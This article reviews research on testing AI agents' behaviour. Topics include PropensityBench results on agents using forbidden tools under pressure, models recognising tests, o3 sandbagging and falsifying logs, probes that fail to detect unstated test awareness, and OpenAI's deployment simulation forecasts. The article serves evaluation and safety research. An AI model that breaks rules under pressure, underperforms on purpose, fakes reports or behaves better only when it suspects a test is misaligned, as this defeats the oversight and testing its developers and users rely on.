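*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) uses 979 scenarios to test whether an agent will break its instructions when the permitted tool keeps failing. Each scenario gives the agent a task and two simulated tools. The safe tool always fails, with a message that the fault is in the system behind it. The other tool works, but the instructions forbid it and describe the harm it would do. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, in which an agent copies itself, gathers resources or dominates other agents.

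The agent then receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure from increasingly senior people. Depending on the version, the messages might describe an approaching deadline, falling revenue or plans to replace the agent. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point. Sehwag and colleagues also gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but left the warnings unchanged. For example, a name that mentioned forced privilege escalation became one about enabling direct access to logs.

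| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure, harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

The rise from the first column to the second isn't due to pressure alone. A run under pressure includes up to 12 extra rounds, each with up to 12 turns, and the safe tool keeps failing whenever the agent tries it. Some agents might have eventually used the forbidden tool even if the extra messages had been friendly reminders. A comparison with neutral messages would separate the effect of pressure from that of time and repeated failure.

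The models' order changed noticeably between these two columns, with a rank correlation of 0.64 across all 12. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the third-lowest score without pressure and the second-highest with it. Renaming the tool hardly changed the order (correlation 0.93), though o4-mini's score nearly quadrupled. An evaluator who tested only tools with alarming names would have ranked the models about right but badly underestimated how often they break the rule.

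Scores also depended on the subject. Under pressure, o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 4.3% of biosecurity scenarios and 31.3% of cybersecurity scenarios. But models that used it more often in one subject usually used it more often in the others. This pattern is much more consistent than the UK institute's result, probably because every scenario in PropensityBench poses the same dilemma. It is evidence that a tendency to break an explicit rule when the permitted method fails carries over between subjects, but weaker evidence about other kinds of misconduct.

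More capable models were not clearly safer. Sehwag and colleagues compared each model's safety, defined as 100 minus its score under pressure, with its rating on LMArena, which is based on people's votes. The correlation was about 0.10. With only 12 models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.6, so capability and safety could still be related. Still, a high rating gave the email company little reason to expect obedience under pressure.

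### Too much and too little caution

In PropensityBench, GPT-4o avoided the forbidden tool by giving up at 52% of the pressure levels. Giving up is the safe response when the only working tool is dangerous, but an email agent that abandoned half its difficult cases would leave many customers without a reply.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use the hill-shaped curve described earlier to represent the harm of both too much and too little. Simply multiplying the two S-shaped curves has a flaw, because the hill gets lower as the limits get closer. With a steepness of 1, the highest chance of success falls from 78% when the limits are four units apart to 39% when they are one unit apart.

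A narrow range shouldn't have this effect. Suppose a model must choose the pot with more money, and the red pot holds $100. If the blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If it holds $200, only a strong preference does. A model that doesn't care about colour should choose correctly every time in both cases. The full formula therefore divides by the height of the peak and makes the sides steeper for narrow ranges:

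P = σ(a′(θ − b_l)) · σ(a′(b_u − θ)) / σ(a′r)², with a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1.

Here θ is the model's propensity, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits, and r is half the distance between them. The chance of success is now 1 midway between the limits and close to one half at each limit. If the upper limit moves towards infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary curve for a capability, which is the special case where a model can't have too much.

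A short instruction can change the level that the formula measures. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote seven system prompts for each propensity, asking for levels from −3 to +3. For most models, the correlation between the requested and measured levels was at least 0.9, with exceptions such as GPT-4o on introversion (0.60). Without any such prompt, GPT-4o leaned towards taking risks, at −1.34, but this value will be different if an operator asks it to be cautious.

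Knowing about propensities has so far improved predictions only slightly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a program to predict which questions a model would answer correctly in six benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service exams. Adding ratings of how much each question depended on three propensities raised AUROC, a measure of how well the program ranks questions the model gets right above those it gets wrong, by 0.019 on benchmarks it hadn't seen and by 0.0015 on those it had. Exams leave little room for boldness or sociability to affect the result. The researchers expect propensities to matter more in long agent tasks, but they haven't tested this.

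### Personality on a questionnaire

Psychologists usually measure personality with questionnaires, and researchers have given the same questionnaires to models. *PTCBench* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, which scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, with a maximum of 60 for each trait. The study tested four models and two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, both running on GPT-4o-mini.

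In neutral conditions, five repetitions gave almost identical scores. The prompt then placed the model in one of six locations, such as a bar or a workplace, or described one of six life events, such as marriage or job loss. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores for openness and extraversion rose by up to 10 points in some locations. Divorce and unemployment caused the largest changes overall. By the researchers' measure, location still affected the four models much less than it affects people. The average effect of being in a bar was between 0.016 and 0.034 for the models, compared with 0.795 for people in earlier research.

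The harness mattered more than the location. Without a harness, GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell about 2 points when the location changed. In the CAMEL harness it fell roughly 4 to 6 points, and in AutoGen it fell almost 20 in several locations. The email company therefore can't learn much about an agent built on GPT-4o-mini from the model's own personality score, even if that score is perfectly repeatable.

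It is less clear what these shifts mean. A model has no job, so if a prompt says it has just become unemployed and then asks whether it feels anxious, it can reasonably follow the prompt by answering as an unemployed person might. The experiment shows that a sentence of context can change the character a model enacts, but not that an agent would handle orders less carefully after reading that sentence. The divorces and job losses the email agent reads about will also mostly be its customers', and a description of someone else's life may have a different effect from one addressed to the model.

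### Values and roles

A model's values would show in what it prioritises when two things it could care about conflict. In the UK institute's experiment, many of these priorities came from the operator. The researchers assigned models one of eight goals, including ethics, practical results, safety, faster progress, individualism and collectivism, and these instructions were among the strongest influences on conduct.

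One run shows how an assigned value can affect a model's decision. A director asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to email a colleague about labour practices at a chip supplier. The company's instructions put practical outcomes above abstract principles and told the model to support decisions that made business sense. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly returned to those instructions, the millions of dollars at stake and its doubts about the director's motives, and it didn't send the email. Järviniemi and colleagues chose this example for its unusual length but report that similar responses were common from this model.

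Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have been following the priorities its operator stated, which would explain its choice in this run at least as well as caring more about profit than about working conditions. To tell the two explanations apart, testers would have to change the stated priority and see whether the model's choice changed with it. Particular goals had more similar effects within a developer's family of models than between families, so training seems to influence how a model handles the values it receives.

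Testing whether values are stable would take many such changes. Suppose an agent has to choose among honesty, profit and a customer's feelings while acting as a clerk, a salesman and a complaints manager. If honesty ranks above profit in all three roles but the rank of the customer's feelings varies, the company using the agent can rely only on its putting honesty above profit. Averaging the rankings from the three roles would hide this difference.

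A model's conduct also depends on the length of the conversation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tool in PropensityBench, it did so at an average pressure level of 1.1. For GPT-4o the average was 5.8, so a test that stopped after two levels would have missed many of its failures. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that models make mistakes more often when their earlier replies contain mistakes. They also cite an attack that succeeded against GPT-4 56% of the time by making gradually more harmful requests over a conversation. The email agent may therefore respond differently to a customer who has been arguing with it for two weeks than to one who opens with the same demand.

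### From an answer to an action

Asking a model how it would behave takes much less work than building a simulated workplace, but its answers may not predict what it does. Sehwag and colleagues asked the models in PropensityBench whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools. On average, the models answered no in more than 99% of scenarios, yet under pressure they used the tools in 10.5% to 79.0% of scenarios, depending on the model.

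This is good evidence that knowing a rule doesn't guarantee obeying it. It is weaker evidence that models misreport their own behaviour, because the question was about the rule, and a model can state a rule correctly and still break it. To test self-knowledge, researchers would have to ask each model how often it expected to use the tool and compare that estimate with how often it did.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that questionnaires, however well written, are unsuited to judging agents. Of the two assumptions described earlier, they call the step from answers to conduct inside a harness "scaffold-generalization" and the step from one real situation to another "situation-generalization". They doubt scaffold-generalization because a questionnaire differs from an agent's work in four ways.

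- **Input.** A questionnaire gives a short description that points out the moral issue. An agent has to notice the issue among emails, files and chat messages.
- **Output.** A model answering a questionnaire often picks from a few options. An agent builds its own course of action, and each step may look harmless.
- **Interaction.** A questionnaire usually ends after one reply, while an agent sees the results of its actions and adjusts.
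- **Processing.** A harness can make the model plan, store notes and break a task into parts, all of which can change what it decides.

They also argue from consistency. If a model predicts different conduct for two descriptions of the same situation, at least one prediction is wrong. Since small changes in wording often change models' answers, many such predictions must be wrong. The argument holds when a model claims it will certainly do something. It is weaker if the model's conduct is a matter of chance, because varying answers could then reflect a real probability.

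The most relevant evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite compares the same models in chat and as agents. Models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. In another experiment, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat evaluations but not in agent tasks. Their other evidence is less relevant. Tools raise a model's accuracy, but this is a change in capability, and attackers' ability to manipulate agents doesn't show how agents treat ordinary customers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also argue that developers would have little reason to build harnesses if answers from the bare model could predict their effects, but people often build things whose effects they can predict because they want those effects.

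Questionnaires might still rank models correctly, even though agents misbehave far more often than their questionnaire answers suggest. Questionnaires given to people predict average conduct much better than single acts, and companies often need only a ranking. Vaugrante and colleagues found a high correlation between stated intentions and harmful behaviour, which offers some support, but they compared one kind of text with another, not text with an agent's actions.

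To settle the question, a study would need to give many models the same questionnaire, run each model in several harnesses and situations, and check whether both the ranking of the models and their rates of behaviour hold. Until someone does this, evaluators should use a model's answers to help choose which actions to test, not to replace those tests.

### A profile in place of an average

At Mischel and Shoda's summer camp, children's average aggression hid steadier patterns of the form "if this situation, then that behaviour". A model could have such a profile too, and it could stay the same while the average moved. The average rate of a behaviour is

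w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …,

where p₁ is the rate in one kind of situation and w₁ is the share of cases that are of that kind. Suppose an agent lies in 2% of its emails when it has no sales target, and a target multiplies the odds of a lie by 10, which gives a rate of about 17%. If a tenth of its emails fall under a target, it lies in 3.5% of them overall. If the company extends the target to six emails in ten, the figure rises to 11%. The agent's profile hasn't changed at all, but anyone relying on the old average would be wrong by a factor of three.

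PropensityBench's results allow a rough test of whether such a profile carries over from one field to another. The table shows the factor by which a harmless tool name multiplied the odds that each of six models under pressure would use the forbidden tool, calculated from the scores in each field.

| Model | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity | Self-proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
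| o4-mini | 12.8 | 13.3 | 5.8 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.9 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| o3 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The pattern is fairly stable. In every field, the name had a large effect on o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, and little or no effect on the two Gemini models. An evaluator who had measured the effect only in chemical security would have correctly predicted which models it would affect strongly in cybersecurity, but not its exact size. For o4-mini, the predicted effect would have been more than twice the actual effect.

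All these scenarios share a template, so the table can't show whether the profile holds in other kinds of task. The UK institute's results suggest that it sometimes wouldn't, since much of the effect of goal conflict on the Claude 4.5 models came from one workplace. Simple profiles also leave a lot out. For a few combinations of model and workplace, Järviniemi and colleagues compared their formula with the best possible prediction from the conditions they had varied. Even a version with extra factors for each workplace captured, on average, only about half of what was predictable. The formula adds up separate effects, so it misses cases where two conditions matter only together, such as a sales target that leads to lies only when nobody reviews the emails. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for a few of these interactions and found nothing significant, but their data were not well suited to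 detecting them.

A profile is therefore more likely than an average to be stable, but only for conditions that testers have varied and in tasks that resemble the test. The email company could measure the agent's rate of false statements in its own mailbox without a sales target, then apply the odds ratio from earlier tests to predict the rate with a target. If the rate without a target were 0.5%, an odds ratio of 10 would predict about 5% with a target. A few hundred test messages with a target would show whether that estimate was roughly right.

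Whether a model suspects it is being tested is harder to vary than a sales target. The Claude 4.5 models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and an evaluator can't simply tell them that they aren't.

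## Does a model behave the same when it recognises a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is probably being tested. The company can deal with most other differences between test and mailbox by testing more widely, with new wordings, longer threads or another harness. But if the agent behaves better whenever it recognises a test, all the company's results contain the same error, and averaging over more situations won't remove it. Telling a model that a situation is real may even backfire, because real customers hardly ever say so.

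The size of the error depends on two things. Suppose the agent lies at a rate p₁ when it takes a message for a test and p₀ when it doesn't. It takes a share q of the test messages for tests, and a share u of the real ones. If nothing else differs, the rate in the test minus the rate in use is

(q − u)(p₁ − p₀).

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent takes 70% of test messages (q) and 10% of real ones (u) to be tests, and that it lies in 2% of the messages it takes to be tests (p₁) and 10% of the rest (p₀). It then lies in 4.4% of test messages and 9.2% of real ones. If it lied equally often in both cases, p₁ − p₀ would be zero and the test would give the same lying rate as real use, however often the agent recognised tests. Most published figures are for how often models recognise tests, which is easier to measure than how recognition changes their behaviour.

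### Three ways to measure awareness

The simplest way to find out whether a model recognises a test is to ask it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models can classify transcripts as tests or real use well above chance. But the question raises the possibility of a test, so a model that answers correctly may not have considered that possibility while doing the original task.

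Researchers can instead search a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test", but this misses any recognition the model doesn't write down. Donnelly and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute comparison in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. It mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* gives the identification rates as 80% for Opus 4.6 and 72% for Opus 4.5, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but in both accounts recognition rose while remarks about it became rarer.

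Removing a model's remarks about being tested doesn't necessarily remove the change in behaviour. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a certain kind of label to program code more often in test-like contexts. They then resampled the reasoning until a detector found no mention of testing. A gap of 7.0% between the two contexts remained in one model, and a gap of 65.3% in another.

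The third method uses a probe, a formula that estimates from a model's activations whether some property is present. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes for six open-weight models from pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. For each model, the best probe could distinguish real conversations from prompts in MASK, the honesty test described at the start (AUROC above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5). When the models answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times each, at least 93.9% of every model's responses did not state any awareness of being tested. The probe's reading barely predicted which responses stated awareness, with correlations below 0.19.

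Such probes may not detect awareness at all. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes mostly respond to the recognisable layout of benchmarks and fail on free-form prompts.

To check a probe properly, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, but not to mention this in its reasoning. With no hint about the setting beyond the model's fictional name, it produced the sign for 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but for only 5.0% of the harmful requests in a safety benchmark. When the instructions said this was an evaluation, the rate for harmful requests rose to 94.3%. The researchers tried ten probes and two other families of methods on the model's activations, and none reliably predicted when the sign would appear.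 The sign is an imperfect label, since it also appeared in 14.8% of real conversations, but a low reading from current tools is still poor evidence that a model hasn't noticed the test.

### Awareness grows during training

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote that it was in an alignment test, and that this affected how often it misbehaved. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced these remarks through a stage of o3's training that used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities, before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no such tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

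The model also reasoned more about graders, rewards and monitoring in general, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming. This reasoning didn't always lead to better conduct. In one test, the model answers a survey privately and then has to give a safety board a copy, which it can falsify. During training, it reasoned more about oversight, but its rate of misconduct was about the same at the end as at the start.

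Another test gives the model a reason to falsify a log. Between the end of this training stage and o3's release, metagaming in that test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for its own sake or learned to stop writing about graders.

Newer models show more awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which is based on automated audits. In these audits, an investigator examines the model's internal states, and a judge then scores how far recognition of a test shaped what the model did. The score was high enough to connect recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found awareness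 in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The 41.1% isn't comparable with Mythos 5.2's 43%, which counts only cases where recognition seems to have affected behaviour.

Even with the 43% figure, a customer can't work out how to correct a test result. cheema objects that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour, so p₁ − p₀ in the formula above could be positive or negative. With an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld its full results on staged blackmail and similar scenarios. Willison quotes the company's explanation that the model had recognised the tests so often that its behaviour in them might not be representative.

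### Changing what the model believes

To measure how recognising a test affects behaviour, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same. The easiest way is to add a sentence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a programming environment that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

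peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers one environment, and the added line mentions behaviour, so it also hints at what the test is for. But if the result holds up, two consecutive versions of a model can differ greatly in how much a test changes them, and a company couldn't carry a correction over from the old version to the new one.

Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a study of a related belief, whether anyone might monitor the answers. Researchers at TCS Research and KIIT Bhubaneswar gave ten mostly older models everyday dilemmas and a rule that required setting aside some value, such as sympathy. When the prompt said that someone might be monitoring them, the models followed the rule about 5 to 50 percentage points more often, depending on the model. About a quarter of the variation in these gaps came from particular pairings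 of model and value, but differences in how the rules were worded for each value could explain part of that.

Researchers can alter a model's test recognition without telling it anything, by steering its activations. Tim Hua recounts that when Anthropic weakened patterns linked to test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned responses sometimes became more common. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the same kind of steering modestly increased that model's cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions and had limited effects elsewhere. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar result, with little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation.

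These experiments suggest that recognising a test makes models more cautious about harmful requests, though the steered pattern might also affect caution directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested this in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences about being tested and other sentences, and held them at their ordinary level. The model then almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer harmful requests.

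Holding 30,000 neurons fixed also reduced refusals on questions where the model had never mentioned a test, from 56.5% to 46.4%. Fixing random neurons instead reduced them only to 54.5%. The drop in remarks about being tested explained only 4% to 10% of the overall fall in refusals. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to an internal pattern that produces refusals. Unstated awareness could account for at most the remaining 39% to 47%. Attributing the whole effect of steering to awareness would therefore overestimate the role of awareness, at least in this model.

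*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Qwen3-30B-Thinking both away from test recognition and towards it. The measure of self-preservation fell in both cases, from 33.2% to 22.4% and 27.0%. If test recognition had been holding self-preservation down, suppressing that recognition should have raised the score. The drop in both directions suggests that steering disturbs the model in other ways, or that the scores vary a lot.

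### What the model thinks the test is for

How a model behaves when it recognises a test can depend on what it takes the test to measure. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* divided Qwen3-32B's remarks about testing into those about its abilities, such as following instructions, and those about its limits. When the model treated the user as testing its abilities, it complied with requests in a safety benchmark 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it treated the user as testing its limits. It refused more often when it made either kind of remark than when it made none, but the increase was much larger for remarks about limits, a difference that a single "awareness rate" hides.

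OpenAI found that a model can look worse than it is when it guesses wrongly about whether it is being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared six models' scores on a test of respecting warnings with their behaviour in similar real cases from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models said they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in the real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

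Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. The lower rate is presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases and real cases only roughly. The models' guesses also weren't assigned at random, so cases that prompted the wrong guess may have been harder for other reasons.

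The email company therefore can't assume that its agent will be less honest in use than in a test. An honesty test that resembles a sales exercise might make the agent lie more than it would to a real customer. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* similarly notes that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences.

### Failing on purpose

Recognising a test can also give a model a reason to underperform deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya discuss, the model answers ordinary knowledge questions but learns that a high score would prevent its release. The released o3 underperformed on purpose in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at the end of capability training. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training in this test, but not in a control version where a low score prevented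 release.

This weakens the evidence from a failed capability test. In the earlier calculation, a capable model passed a well-designed test 95% of the time, and a failure left a 5% probability that the model had the ability. If a capable model also deliberately failed 10.8% of the attempts it would otherwise have passed, its chance of passing would drop to 85%, and a failure would leave a probability of about 13%. If a model underperformed every time it recognised the test, a failure would be almost worthless as evidence. IAPS warns that a developer might release a model without the safeguards its real abilities call for.

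A genuine success still shows that a model can solve a problem, even if it recognised the test, because recognition doesn't enable it to solve problems beyond its ability. The only uncertainty is whether the model will make the same effort outside tests.

Test recognition is less likely to distort results for capability than results for restraint, honesty and compliance with oversight. A model passes a test of these last three by not taking an opportunity to misbehave, and it may do so simply because it suspects it is being tested. The company therefore has more reason to trust a test showing that its agent can find the refund tool than one showing that the agent never misuses it.

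### The case that recognition changes little

Models may recognise a test and still behave as usual, as people often do. Donnelly and colleagues report that when Knecht and colleagues added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, the models' answers changed slightly at most. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1%.

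Anthropic suggests a harmless explanation for the steering results on Opus 4.6. Classifying a request as a possible test may be part of how the model detects misuse, and it would classify a real criminal's request the same way. In that case u, the share of real cases that the model classifies as tests, would be high where caution matters, and the test would overstate the model's caution only a little.

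The sceptics are probably right about many models and behaviours. But inserting remarks tests only stated awareness, and most of these experiments used open-weight models weaker than the leading ones. If others can reproduce the large drop in Fable 5.2's cheating, it would be hard to reconcile with the view that recognition never matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should take the findings on awareness into account.

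A decisive experiment would keep the task identical, change only whether the model classifies it as a test, and confirm that change by more than one method. It would compare the result with the effect of an equally large but irrelevant change to the model, as Feng and colleagues did with random neurons, and measure honesty and obedience as well as refusals.

The email company can run a simpler check by placing messages with known answers among the real ones and comparing the agent's replies with those it gave to the same messages in the test. It would need about 600 messages in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in lies from 2% to 5% of replies, at the usual 5% significance level. The planted messages would have to look ordinary, with real order numbers and working tools, or the agent could recognise them as tests too.

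## How well have tests before release predicted behaviour after it?

The company can use planted messages to check whether its agent behaves in the mailbox as it did in the test, but only after the agent has started answering customers, which is too late for a forecast. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT, then compared the forecasts with what the models did after release.

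### Replaying real conversations

Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. Researchers take a random sample of conversations that users had with the model currently in service, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The candidate model, which OpenAI has not yet released, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. For each known kind, a grader (GPT-5 Thinking with fixed instructions) labels the replies that show it. Their share of all replies is the forecast.
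5. After release, the same grader labels replies from real traffic, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded ChatGPT Enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files. The grader looked for 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine other behaviours, such as lying about what a tool returned.

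The email company could do the same with last month's messages. It would cut each thread off after the customer's latest message, have the new agent answer that message, and count the false statements without sending the replies. The mix of cases would be realistic, at least for last month.

Replayed conversations also look less like tests than traditional evaluations do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the runs in each group of traditional tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 5.1% for simulated traffic.

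### More common or less common

Before a release, a developer wants to know whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI already had a set of Challenging Prompts for this purpose, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Deployment simulation and Challenging Prompts were both used to predict changes in nine kinds of disallowed content at three releases. In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

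Much of that gap comes from the extremism category, where the Challenging Prompts produced no failures in any of the models. They therefore predicted no change at all three releases, and each prediction counted as a miss. On the other ten large changes, simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. On the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine. Neither result on the smaller changes is clearly better than chance.

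Scores on hard prompts also don't directly estimate how often a model fails in real use. GPT-5.1 failed 29.4% of the Challenging Prompts for harassment but produced harassment in 70.4 of every 100,000 real replies, about 400 times less often.

### Assuming that nothing changes

Simulation estimates each rate directly. Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three models), the forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

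The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some behaviours are far more common than others. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, the most common behaviour was about 150 times as frequent as the rarest, so anyone who knew roughly which behaviours were common could get a high correlation. The simplest such forecast assumes that each behaviour will be as common in the new model as in the last one. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, its correlation with the real rates is 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the simulation. Both have a median error of a factor of 1.5.

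The table shows some of these rates per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
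| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Stating that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Williams and colleagues had planned a formal comparison with the baseline. If the grader finds K cases in N replies and the forecast rate was f, the forecast receives a penalty of

−[K log f + (N − K) log(1 − f)].

The penalty is small if the forecast gave the observed count a high probability. Simulation had a smaller penalty than the baseline, which assumed the previous model's rate, for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Its average penalty was slightly higher, so the study found no overall gain from simulation.

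That result depends on a few common behaviours, which this penalty weights most heavily. Underestimating fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 added more to the simulation's penalty than underestimating calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Leaving fabricated facts out of the comparison would have put the simulation ahead on average, while leaving out lying about tools would have put it further behind.

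The researchers finalised these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results. They later found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. With the wrong figure, the simulation had done slightly better than the baseline, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Simulation was more useful for behaviours whose rates changed more. Its predictions were closer than the baseline's for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9.

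The baseline's success is evidence that many behaviours occur at fairly stable rates from one model to the next. For the nine behaviours that changed little, the old model's record in use usually predicted the new model's behaviour better than a simulation of the new model did. Some of this stability may come from users who keep asking for the same kinds of thing.

But the baseline can't predict that lying about tools will triple, and it gives any new behaviour a rate of zero. The email company also has no previous rate to use if this is its first agent. Calculator hacking was a new behaviour in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that an audit of simulated traffic would have revealed it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

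### Where the errors came from

To find out why some forecasts were so far off, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversation openings from its own traffic after release. Let F be the original forecast, based on GPT-5.2's conversations, S the rate in the second simulation, and A the real rate. Then

F/A = (F/S) × (S/A).

F/S shows the effect of the change in conversations between the two models. S/A shows the effect of differences between the simulation and the live product, such as how the tools respond. These effects can partly cancel out, for instance when the old conversations make a forecast too low and the simulated tools make it too high.

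S/A accounted for most of the error in the forecasts that were furthest off. With a perfect copy of the live product, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live system's, which they say they have since fixed. New forecasts would be needed to measure how much the fix helps.

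Rates also varied while a single model was in service. For the typical behaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, though the biggest changes came with new models. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's standing instructions during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. A forecast based on the most recent conversations might do better than one based on several months of conversations.

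Copying the live product is harder for agents, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls and files that have since changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that researchers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Another model was given a real and a simulated run side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only services.

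The email company would also need a copy of its order records as they stood when each message arrived. The agent could then look up a late parcel or issue a refund without moving any money.

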